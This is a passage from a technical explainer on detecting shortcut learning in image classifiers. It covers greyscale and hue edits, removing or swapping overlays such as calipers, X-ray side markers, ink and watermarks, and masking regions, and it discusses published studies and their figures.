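Most of this leak probably comes from information about the object rather than from brightness. Chen and colleagues also used photographs of objects in the wrong colour. Once these were grey, probes could hardly recover the false colour, but they could still predict the typical one. The encoders evidently retained enough about the object to indicate its usual colour, so converting an image to greyscale can't remove a colour that the model can infer from the object.

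Chen and colleagues also applied histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's grey values evenly over the available range. This lowered the 48.6% to 43.8%. The method helps when one class is brighter overall, as happens with a tint. But it keeps the order of brightness within each image, so a pale border stays paler than the picture inside it.

When only two colours matter, the greyscale weights can be chosen to turn both into the same grey. With 0.25R + 0.25G + 0.5B, yellow and blue both become 127.5. Pixels that were already grey don't change, because the weights add up to 1, but other colours can come out lighter or darker than in the standard conversion. Pure green (0, 255, 0) becomes 64 instead of 150, so it makes sense to run the standard conversion as well.

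### Changing colours without removing them

Channel shuffling rearranges the red, green and blue values in the same way across the whole image, which can turn yellow into cyan or magenta. Colours that differed before still differ afterwards, so a colour cue stays just as predictive if every image gets the same shuffle. This fixed shuffle still shows whether a trained model relies on particular colours. Using a different random shuffle for each image also breaks the link between colour and class.

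Hue rotation uses the HSV description of colour, which consists of hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue channels). The tester adds a fixed angle to every hue. Half a turn swaps yellow and blue. A third of a turn in either direction shifts the three channels by one place, so two of the five possible channel shuffles are also hue rotations.

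| Edit | What it preserves | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Y, outlines, most texture | Removes hue and saturation; merges colours of equal Y |
| Channel shuffling | Grey areas, the plain average of the three channels | Colours and their Y |
| Hue rotation | Grey areas, saturation, value | Hue and Y |
| Recolouring one object | Everything outside the object | The object's colour and usually its Y |

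Shuffling and rotation both change perceived brightness (Y). Turning yellow into blue lowers Y from 226 to 29, so a model might react to the drop in brightness rather than the change in hue. Recolouring a red object dark green (0, 130, 0) avoids this, since Y stays at 76.

Recolouring a single object also shows which part of the image matters. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recolours photographs to test vision-language models on questions whose answers don't depend on colour. A segmentation model first outlines the objects in each photograph. The researchers then rotate the hue of the whole image, the object in the question, or the largest region unrelated to the question by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. After people discarded photographs with unnatural or barely visible changes, 493 remained, each with nine recoloured versions.

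Liang and colleagues count a model as robust on a photograph only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine versions. GPT-4o was robust on 46.2% of the photographs, and on 69.9% when told to reason step by step. It is hard to infer reliance on colour from these numbers, because a model that ignored colour entirely but got a random 5% of answers wrong would score only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A model also fails on a photograph if it was wrong about the original. Comparing the flip rates for the three regions would be more informative.

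In the invented hospital's ultrasound images, the tissue is already grey, so all the whole-image edits change only the coloured calipers. Yellow calipers become pale grey marks of the same shape in the same place. Testing in greyscale would show whether the classifier uses the calipers' colour, but the tester has to erase them to find out whether it uses them at all.

### How much accuracy models lose without colour

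Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are the classic type of image classifier. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) compare colour with two other kinds of visual information by suppressing one kind at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains.

To suppress shape, the researchers cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffle them. A three-by-three grid mostly destroys the overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts. To suppress texture, they use a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To suppress colour, they convert the image to grey. As a check, they also suppress shape by rotating the squares, texture by ordinary blurring, and colour by shuffling the channels.

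The researchers checked the shape and texture edits on 800 ImageNet photographs with four measures. Two estimate how much texture remains, using the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of high-frequency energy, which comes from fine detail. The other two estimate how much shape remains by comparing edges and brightness gradients before and after the edit. A score of 1 means no loss. The bilateral filter left an average of 0.52 for texture and 0.80 for shape, while shuffling on the six-by-six grid left 1.00 for texture and 0.18 for shape. The texture scores can't exceed 1, so they wouldn't reflect any false texture that the new edges add. All four measures work on grey images, so they can't assess the colour edit, and it remains unknown whether some colour information survived as brightness.

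To compare the models with people, Burgert and colleagues picked 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet50 classified most confidently. Twenty participants saw each photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, then chose among the 16 category names or "not clear". The models classified the same images, and an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy after each edit as a fraction of accuracy on the originals.

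| | Shape suppressed (6 × 6) | Texture suppressed | Greyscale | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| CLIP | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.936 |
| ResNet50 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.881 |

CLIP is an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and MobileNetV3 is a small network. People lost almost no accuracy on grey photographs, so the photographs still held enough information for the task. MobileNetV3 lost 14% of its accuracy. It may have relied on colours that usually accompany the objects, or it may cope badly with grey photographs in general. The 0.5 threshold also accounts for a small part of the loss, because a model's confidence can fall below it without the top answer changing. Counting top answers instead raised ResNet50's greyscale figure from 0.924 to 0.944.

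They then trained ResNet50 networks on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images, with five datasets of each. These datasets have different numbers of classes, which makes plain ratios misleading, so the researchers rescaled the scores:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{sup}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here A_sup is the accuracy after the edit, A_orig is the accuracy on the originals, and A_chance is 1 divided by the number of classes. The rescaled score is 0 at chance and 1 at the original accuracy. If a two-class model falls from 90% to 70% when the images are made grey, its rescaled score is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.5, so it has lost half of its advantage over guessing. The plain ratio, 70/90 = 0.78, makes the loss look smaller. If one class is much more common than the others, the rescaled score only works with balanced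 accuracy, because a model that always answers with the common class would otherwise beat A_chance.

On everyday photographs, the networks lost little performance when the images were converted to greyscale, but a lot when the squares were small. Greyscale substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, which include skin lesions, blood cells and stained tissue, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The networks for aerial and satellite images lost the most performance when texture was removed, but removing colour also affected them. Channel shuffling gave similar results overall, though it reduced performance on skin lesions more than greyscale did.

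How much a network relies on colour depends on its training as well as the task. Networks that had first learned from ImageNet lost up to 20% less on the aerial and satellite images when texture or colour was missing. Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two kinds of information at once in everyday photographs. Accuracy fell least when only shape remained, and almost all of it was lost when only colour remained.

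They acknowledge that shape, texture and colour overlap, so an edit can reduce one of them but never isolate it. The edits may also damage the image in other ways, and some resemble distortions that the pretrained models were trained on. As a control for shuffling squares, they laid the grid lines over an intact picture. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet50's relative accuracy to 0.540, while shuffling reduced it to 0.069. The human results come from very brief glimpses and a short list of categories, so they may not apply to ordinary viewing.

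### Why a drop in greyscale doesn't prove a shortcut

Colour is a core cue in images of moles and of tissue that pathologists stain to tell its parts apart, so the medical results don't show that the classifiers rely on shortcuts. A classifier that did just as well without colour would be ignoring evidence.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found a case where passing the greyscale test was the fault. They trained a model, SmolVLA, to control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. When the images were changed from colour to grey, its success rate on three sets of simulated tasks fell from 81% to 0%, from 89% to 10% and from 58% to 0%. A second version, trained on images with random changes of colour, brightness and sharpness, did about as well in grey as in colour.

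The second version looks far better when colour is irrelevant, but it does worse when the task depends on colour. In a test on a real robot, the researchers asked it to grasp either the red or the blue of two otherwise identical balls. The original version succeeded 78.8% of the time and the colour-randomised version 48.8%. In 90% of its failures, the colour-randomised version grasped the wrong ball, because it had learned to ignore colour altogether. When the researchers randomised everything except hue in training, success rose to 95.0%.

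Greyscale scores are also hard to interpret without each model's own colour score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested nine models on grey ImageNet photographs. One of them, adversarially trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes, scored about 13 percentage points below the baseline. Such models are often less accurate on ordinary photographs too, so some of that gap may be unrelated to colour.

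To check whether a drop comes from a shortcut, the tester can remove colour from the core and peripheral cues separately. For a mole with blue ink beside it, the tester would make one copy with only the lesion in grey and another with everything except the lesion in grey. If the diagnosis changes only when the lesion is grey, the classifier is probably using legitimate evidence. If it changes when the surroundings are grey, peripheral colour is the more likely cause, although the diagnosis may also change because a coloured lesion on a grey background is an unusual image.

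Replacing the background colour gives stronger evidence than removing it. If healthy images tend to have a bluish background, the tester can give diseased images the same background without changing the lesions. If the edit only disrupts the model, its errors should vary, but if the model relies on background colour, its predictions should shift towards "healthy". Giving healthy images the background typical of diseased ones should shift predictions towards "diseased".

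### Cues in conflict

That last edit puts two cues in conflict. The best-known study of this type is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019), and the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper is a response to it. The 2019 study used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make 1,280 images with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a keyboard with an elephant's skin. If a model's answer matches the shape's category n_s times and the texture's category n_t times, its shape bias is n_s/(n_s + n_t). CNNs mostly chose the texture's category, while people mostly chose the shape's.

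Burgert and colleagues think the images favoured this result. The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are unrecognisable. When they asked 88 people to name the categories, agreement on texture was only 0.29 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bias score also doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score, 0.8, as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. The scoring also considers only a limited list of categories. If a model's top answer is "rabbit", which isn't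 on the list, its highest-ranked answer from the list counts instead. With all of ImageNet's categories allowed, CNNs named the shape in 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%, so in most images they recognised neither.

Kim and colleagues instead show shape and texture in separate images and record how highly the model ranks the right category among all its possible answers. A ResNet50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49, or no preference, on the new ones. This supports Burgert and colleagues' conclusion with a different method, although the new images also use different categories, chosen because their shape or texture is easy to recognise. Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression study for not fully accounting for low-level texture.

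Suppression measures how well a model does without a cue, while conflict measures which cue it follows when two cues conflict. Neither test can replace the other, because a model may follow a conspicuous colour in a conflict and still do well on grey images. A preference for shape over texture also doesn't show whether a model relies on colour. In *The Shape of Events*, a model trained on style-transferred images to encourage the use of shape did no better on grey images than the baseline.

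### Greyscale tests of vision-language models

Liang and colleagues also tested 32 vision-language models available in early 2025 on grey versions of the images in their questions about colour. Accuracy fell on most kinds of question, as expected. Most models improved on two kinds where colour misleads the viewer, judging colours in optical illusions and counting camouflaged animals or objects. About half the models did better in grey at counting colours and at reading numbers hidden in coloured dots, which suggests that many of their original answers were guesses.

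A grey image can also lead a model to fill in the missing colour. Chen and colleagues showed three vision-language models grey pictures and asked what colour the object in the image was. The right answer was always "grey", but the models gave it only 15% to 23% of the time. The researchers suspect that the answers came partly from learned associations with the objects, or from a general bias towards certain answers. So if a model gives the same answer about a banana in grey as in colour, it may still have used the yellow in the original.

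Converting a photograph to grey can even add a cue. Zhou and colleagues showed models 1,200 pairs of colour photographs taken between 1952 and 2025 and asked which photograph in each pair was older. They then repeated the question with the older photograph in grey, and again with the newer one in grey.

| Correct answers | Both in colour | Older one grey | Newer one grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
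| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |

The models evidently took grey as a sign of age. Losing information can't explain this pattern, because it might lower accuracy towards 50%, which is chance, but not to 24.9%, and it shouldn't raise accuracy. Grey is a sensible clue to age in photographs generally, but not in these, which were all originally in colour. Anyone who tests such a model with greyscale should therefore check whether grey itself suggests an answer. The study includes no pairs with both photographs in grey. Grey couldn't favour either answer in such pairs, so they would show how much the loss of colour itself affects accuracy.

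## Removing, swapping and adding overlays

The tester can check whether the invented hospital's classifier uses the calipers by erasing them, swapping them between images, or drawing them on images that had none. These edits work for any overlay, such as the letters on an X-ray, a surgeon's ink or a watermark.

### How to remove an overlay

To remove an overlay, the tester finds it and covers it with a mask, a map of the image that marks which pixels to replace. The tester then widens the mask, fills in the masked area and checks for remnants of the overlay.

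The best way to find an overlay depends on what it looks like. Scanner logos and patient details usually sit in the same place on every image from one machine, so a fixed rectangle works until someone changes the machine or its settings. A text detector can locate words anywhere in an image but may miss a caliper cross or a dotted line. White letters on an X-ray can be as bright as bone and have no colour to distinguish them, so a person may have to outline them by hand. Artefact masks already exist for a few collections, such as the ISIC 2019 skin photographs.

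Coloured marks are relatively easy to find on a grey scan. Grey pixels have equal red, green and blue values, so their saturation is 0, while pure yellow (255, 255, 0) has a saturation of 1. A rule such as "hue near yellow and saturation above 0.5" will therefore find yellow calipers, but it tends to miss their edges, because drawing software smooths a line by blending its outermost pixels with the background. A pixel that is one quarter yellow and three quarters light tissue (200, 200, 200) has a value of about (214, 214, 150). Its saturation is (214 − 150)/214 = 0.30, which is below the rule's threshold, so erasing the caliper leaves a faint yellow outline.

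Widening the mask, or dilation, covers the edge pixels where a mark blends into the tissue. A 3 × 3 dilation adds one pixel on every side of the mask, and a 5 × 5 dilation adds two. Widening also deletes tissue. For a line 200 pixels long and one pixel wide, the mask grows from 200 pixels to about 600 after a 3 × 3 dilation and about 1,000 after a 5 × 5 one. It's best to widen the mask at full resolution, since shrinking an image blends the marks further into the tissue.

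Every method of filling the gap can introduce new artefacts. The crudest is a black box. Interpolation blends the values on either side of the gap. Fast marching works inwards from the edge and gives each missing pixel a weighted average of its known neighbours. Navier–Stokes inpainting uses equations from fluid flow to extend lines of equal brightness into the gap. Generative models can create the missing content, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use them for such edits, with other models filtering the results.

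A recent heart ultrasound study shows the whole procedure. Megahed, Megahed and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Models for Cardiac Ultrasound View Classification*, used 37,736 images of a phantom, a physical model that stands in for a patient. They proceeded as follows:

1. They blacked out everything outside a 120-degree pie slice with its point at the middle of the bottom edge and a radius of 90% of the image height.
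2. They cropped each image at fixed coordinates to remove borders and the scanner's own text.
3. They converted the images to HSV and applied thresholds for yellow, blue and red, the usual colours of measurement marks.
4. They widened the resulting masks with a 5 × 5 dilation.
5. They filled the masked pixels with the Navier–Stokes method in OpenCV.

Two classifiers then recognised the view of the heart with accuracies of 99.33% and 98.99%. Megahed and colleagues write that the inpainting ensured that these scores reflect anatomy, but this is an assumption, because they report neither a check for remnants nor scores on the unedited images. Step 3 would also erase the red and blue that show blood flow in colour Doppler scans, so anyone who copies the procedure would need to recheck the colour thresholds.

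To check for remnants, the tester can run the detector again on the filled images and inspect a sample with the contrast turned up. A stricter check is to train a small classifier to recognise which images used to have an overlay. However, operators choose which images to mark, so the classifier might succeed by recognising the kind of image they choose. To avoid this, the tester can take unmarked images, draw calipers on a random half of them, erase those calipers with the usual procedure, and train the classifier to pick out that half. If the classifier beats chance on new images, the procedure leaves traces.

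### Simple and learned removal in fetal ultrasound

During pregnancy scans, operators save certain standard views, label them and measure them with calipers. The label and the arrangement of the calipers both give clues to the view. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort these images into head, abdomen, femur and other. All 2,830 training images had text or calipers on them. The network correctly classified 97.0% of 423 test images with overlays and 85.6% of 391 test images without them.

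Those are different images, however, and the ones without overlays were of lower quality, since operators mark the images they intend to use. Some of the gap may therefore not be due to the overlays. The researchers then avoided this problem by erasing the overlays from the training images in six ways, retraining the network each time, and scoring it on the same test images as before. They repeated this ten times with different training samples, and the table gives the average accuracies.

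| Overlays in the training images | Test images with overlays | Test images without overlays | Images from another country, without overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 95.8% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Interpolation | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast marching | 96.7% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| GAN | 95.9% | 92.7% | 80.4% |
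| U-Net | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |

Image quality can't explain the rise from 85.6% to 93.8%, because the test images didn't change. The network evidently learned more about the anatomy when the overlays were removed from its training data. This experiment tests how overlays affect what a network learns during training. Erasing them from the test images would show how they affect a network that has already been trained.

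The last two methods in the table are neural networks. The U-Net takes in a marked image and outputs a clean one. The GAN has one network that produces clean images and a second that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Neither did clearly better than interpolation, which needs no training. Mikolaj and colleagues suggest this is because the learned methods redraw the whole image, while the simple ones change only the marked pixels. The learned methods may also fill gaps with a generic texture, whereas interpolation uses the tissue beside the gap.

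The training data for the two networks probably mattered as well. The U-Net's training targets were images that interpolation had already cleaned, and the GAN learned from interpolated images with markings pasted back on, so neither had anything better than interpolation to learn from. Also, letters and calipers are thin, so the neighbouring pixels are a good guide to what lies under them.

Black boxes did slightly worse than the other fills. A black box hides a mark's colour and shape but not its position, so the arrangement of the boxes can still reveal the view.

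None of the methods helped on images from another country. In a second experiment, where 23% of the training images already had no overlays, the unedited training set gave 84.7% on the foreign images and the six edited sets gave 80.9% to 83.1%. Only two of the differences were statistically significant. The foreign collection included scans from earlier in pregnancy and probably a different mix of "other" views. Erasing the overlays solved the problem they caused, but other problems seem to have mattered more on these images.

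### The same frame before and after annotation

Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, asked whether calipers also affect segmentation, where a model outlines organs and doesn't have to name anything. One might expect this task to be safe, because no caliper reveals the complete outline of an organ. The researchers used 3,775 ultrasound images showing 13 structures, and scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient:

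$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here A is the set of pixels inside the model's outline, and B is the set inside the doctor's. On the percentage scale they use, the score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match.

They scored the model on the original test images, then on the same images with the text and calipers removed by inpainting. The scores fell by 2 to 6 points across the four views. But the test had no placebo edit, so damage from the inpainting could account for some of the fall.

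A second test in the same paper needed no inpainting, because it used 110 screen recordings that contain the same frame before and after annotation. In these recordings, an operator finds a view, freezes the picture and then adds text and calipers. Lin and colleagues compared the model's outlines on the two versions of the frame, again with the Dice coefficient, and did the same for a model they had trained on cleaned images.

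| | Head | Abdomen | Femur | Cervix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the doctor, overlays present | 77.0 | 82.1 | 93.8 | 76.3 |
| Match with the doctor, overlays inpainted | 70.9 | 78.9 | 91.8 | 71.8 |
| Match before and after annotation, ordinary model | 89.1 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 82.4 |
| Match before and after annotation, model trained on cleaned images | 98.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 97.0 |

The calipers cover a little tissue, so a small change in the outline would not be surprising. The bottom row shows roughly how small it can be. The ordinary model's outlines changed considerably more, and no fill was involved. These figures measure only how much the outlines moved, not which outline was better, but together with the inpainting result they are good evidence that the model relied on the marks. This matters because a tool that highlights organs during a scan has to work before anyone has placed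 a caliper.

### Why swapping can tell you more than removing

Removing an overlay is an imprecise test of whether the model uses it. If the model does, its answer may change, but it may also change because the filled-in area looks odd or because the model has rarely seen an image without an overlay. Most chest X-rays carry a letter marking the patient's left or right side. When every image has such a marker, its presence carries no information about the disease, though its style might.

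Swapping overlays between a diseased and a healthy image is a more specific test. If the model uses the marker's style, its disease score should fall for the diseased image and rise for the healthy one. Both images still have a marker, so a missing marker can't explain these changes. Pasting may leave visible seams, but seams are unlikely to move the two scores in opposite directions.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used such a swap in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. Their positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers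 made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the output. The maps often highlighted the side markers, which looked different in the two sources.

They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the log odds of COVID-19, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network outputs. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing its odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying its odds by about a million.

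As a control, they exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size between the two images. They calculated the p-value as (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker swap in the same direction. The p-value was 0.000999, or 1/1,001, for the positive image, which means r was 0. For the negative image it was 0.005, which corresponds to an r of 4.

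This is convincing evidence that the markers mattered in these two images. It doesn't show how often they matter, because the p-values come from comparing places within one pair of X-rays, not from comparing patients. The random patches control for pasting in general, but few of them would have contained bright lettering. Swapping markers between two negative images would be a closer control, since it pastes in a letter without changing what the letter suggests about the diagnosis.

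DeGrave and colleagues also applied the method to anatomy. In the positive X-rays, the shoulders tended to lie right at the upper edge. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image up into the top corners, its log odds rose by 6.57, again more than with almost all random patches. Shoulder position differed in the same way in their second collection, from Spain. A test on images from another hospital can therefore miss a shortcut if the same cue works there.

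### Adding ink and rulers to skin photographs

The tester can also add an overlay to an image that lacks one, which avoids having to fill in the pixels behind a removed overlay. The 2019 surgical ink study used real ink, so the ink could not be dismissed as artificial-looking. But its two photographs of each lesion may differ slightly in angle or lighting, and this design requires access to patients.

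Drawing the overlay on digitally keeps everything else in the image identical, but the test is valid only if the drawn version affects the model as a real one would. Winkler and colleagues, who ran the ink study, examined this with rulers in 2021. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) reports that Winkler's team found no statistically significant difference between superimposed rulers and real ones. That is reassuring, though a small study could miss a modest difference.

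Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei obtained the photographs from the ink study and superimposed rulers on the plain ones. They could not get the commercial classifier, so they trained their own and deliberately built the shortcut into it. For the ink test, they removed all images of benign lesions with ink from the training data and added 20 altered copies of each image of a melanoma with ink. They did much the same for rulers, with 18 copies.

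| Training data skewed towards | AUC on plain photographs | AUC with the overlay added | Best AUC with the overlay after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink on melanomas | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.957 |
| Rulers beside melanomas | 0.999 | 0.831 | 0.958 |

The last column refers to training methods that penalise a network for encoding the overlay. The best method differed between ink and rulers. The table shows that the test detects a known shortcut, which is worth confirming before trusting a negative result. It does not measure how common such shortcuts are in ordinary classifiers, because the researchers planted these ones.

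As in the ink study, the AUC probably understates the problem, because the researchers added the ruler to both benign and malignant lesions. Reporting specificity at a fixed threshold avoids this, as does adding the ruler only to benign lesions, where relying on it gives the wrong answer.

### A watermark on every ImageNet photograph

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

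To test whether the watermark was to blame, they put a similar one on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The added watermark was half-transparent and repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for some of the 19 models in their main comparison.

| | Accuracy on original images | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons | Change in average "carton" probability |
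|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |
| Average of all 19 | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

The carton column is the most informative. Every model recognised more cartons with the watermark added, even though it hides part of the picture and should make them harder to recognise. Only a link between watermarks and cartons explains this well. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so +40 means 20 more cartons and +12 means six. The smaller differences between models in this column may be due to chance.

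The fall in overall accuracy is harder to interpret, because it combines the effect of the shortcut with the damage from writing across the picture. For the CLIP models, the average probability of "carton" hardly rose, so almost none of their lost accuracy can come from mistaking other things for cartons. The damage also depends on the lettering. When the researchers tried other watermarks of about the same size on ResNet-50, Korean text lowered overall accuracy by 12.3 points, the English word "shortcut" by 6.4 and Japanese text by 2.7. They chose the version with the largest effect, which also looked most like the watermarks in the training set, so the 26.7-point drop is close to a worst case.

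The CLIP models in the table weren't trained on ImageNet's labels, but some were trained on LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images in which Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons. A bigger training set doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut if images on the web contain the same correlation.

*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapts ImageNet-W for the encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. It leaves the encoders unchanged and trains small classifiers on top, using images watermarked with class names. This plants a shortcut to test methods for deleting a cue from an encoder's output. It doesn't show whether the encoders had already learned the carton shortcut, so the 2023 figures may not hold for current models. Checking a particular model requires rerunning the test, which needs only public photographs, a few lines of code and the model's answers. Vision-language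 models can also read the words in an overlay, and for that reason alone misleading text or stickers can affect them.

### What a positive or negative result means

An edit is more likely to flip an answer that was already close to flipping. Suppose calipers always add 2 to a classifier's log odds of disease. Erasing them from a scan with log odds of 5 leaves 3, so the predicted probability falls from 99% to 95% and the diagnosis stays the same. Adding them to a scan with log odds of −1 gives +1, so the probability rises from 27% to 73% and the diagnosis flips. The calipers change the log odds by the same amount in both scans, but counting flips would detect the effect only in the second. This may partly explain why removing coloured patches from benign lesions changed far fewer diagnoses than pasting them beside malignant ones. When the model supplies probabilities, it makes sense to report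 the change in log odds along with the flip rate.

| Edit | If the answers change | If they don't change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The model used the overlay, or it reacted to the fill or to the overlay's absence | Other evidence was sufficient, or remnants preserved the cue |
| Swap | If the answers shift in opposite directions as predicted, the model uses the difference between the overlays | The model may still use the presence of an overlay, which the swap left unchanged |
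| Add | If the answers shift towards the class that usually has the overlay, the overlay alone can mislead the model. Other shifts may come from covered content or an unusual image | The added overlay may not resemble real ones closely enough, or the answers were already far on one side |

Even a genuine effect doesn't prove that the model learned the link from its training data. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) studied dark corners, the shadow of the dermatoscope's round lens, in skin photographs. Testers can remove these corners as they would an overlay, though they aren't strictly overlays. The team trained a classifier only on photographs without dark corners. On photographs with large ones, it labelled 99% of the melanomas as melanoma, but also 99% of the other lesions. After the corners were filled in by fast marching, sensitivity fell from 99% to 72% and specificity rose from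 1% to 50%.

The classifier can't have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma, because its training images contained none, though a tester who saw only these figures might think it had. Perhaps it treated the corners as dark tissue, since melanomas are often dark brown or black. The finding is still important for anyone who uses the classifier, but the remedy is different. If the classifier had learned the link, the developer would break the correlation in the training data. Pewton and colleagues instead added realistic artificial dark corners to every training image. Specificity on the photographs with large corners rose to 80%, but sensitivity fell to 39%.

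A negative result applies only to the overlay tested. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that testing for a known shortcut can't establish that a model uses meaningful features, because the model may rely on a different, unidentified shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that even a collection of edits never covers all the shortcuts in real data.

### When the overlay covers core content

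Unlike a letter in the corner of an X-ray, calipers can hide details that matter for the diagnosis, because operators place them on the structure they are measuring. A round lesion 40 pixels across contains about 1,260 pixels. A five-pixel-wide mask over a caliper line through its middle covers about 200 of them, or 16%. The ends of the line lie on the lesion's edge, where an irregular outline may be a sign of cancer, and inpainting would probably smooth that outline.

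In such cases, removal takes away evidence as well as the cue, and a change in the answer could come from either. It can also make the original label doubtful, because the edited image may no longer show what the doctor saw. Removing ink that runs across a mole causes the same problem. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that cropping out the ink has worked, but that an experienced dermatologist has to do it so that nothing important is lost. Adding an overlay across the lesion also removes evidence, because it hides tissue in the edited copy.

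The best solution is to find the frame from before the annotation, as in the screen recordings of pregnancy scans. If that frame no longer exists, the tester can calculate how much of the region of interest each mask covers and report the images with no overlap separately. For the rest, clinicians can diagnose the edited images without seeing the originals. If they also make more mistakes than on the originals, the edit has removed diagnostic information, so the model's mistakes on those images are poor evidence of a shortcut.

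## Masking whole regions of the image

The edits described so far all require the tester to suspect a particular shortcut, such as a tint, a ruler or a set of calipers. A tester who doesn't suspect one can start from the core cue instead, because people usually know where in the image the evidence should be. The tester hides this region of interest, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray, and checks whether the model still does better than chance. Then the tester hides everything else instead. Both edits require an outline of the region.

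| | Good results with only the region visible | Poor results with only the region visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Good results with the region hidden** | Either part of the image is enough | The model relies on the surroundings, or can't cope with the region on its own |
| **Poor results with the region hidden** | The model relies on the region | The model needs both parts, or any masking disrupts it |

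### Masking the test images, or the training images too

A tester can mask only the test images and run the existing model on them to find out which regions that model uses. Masking the training images as well and training a new model on them shows what a model can learn from the regions left visible. If a network trained and tested on images with the lungs masked can still detect pneumonia, something outside the lungs must predict the label.

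The original model may fail on masked images because its training images had no large black patches. Training a new model on masked images avoids this problem, but the new model may learn cues that the original doesn't use, because better ones are hidden. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.90 on full images and 0.55 with the region hidden, while a new network trained with the region hidden reaches 0.80. The surroundings then contain a usable shortcut, but there is little sign that the original classifier uses it. If the original had also scored 0.80 with the region hidden, that would be strong evidence that it draws on the surroundings.

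### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran both kinds of test. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, with lung outlines drawn by another network, and prepared five versions of each image:

- the full image
- the lungs hidden along their outline
- the lungs hidden by a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around them
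- only the lungs visible, cut out along their outline
- only the bounding box visible

They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on each version and tested it on all five. The networks had to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and effusion (fluid around the lungs).

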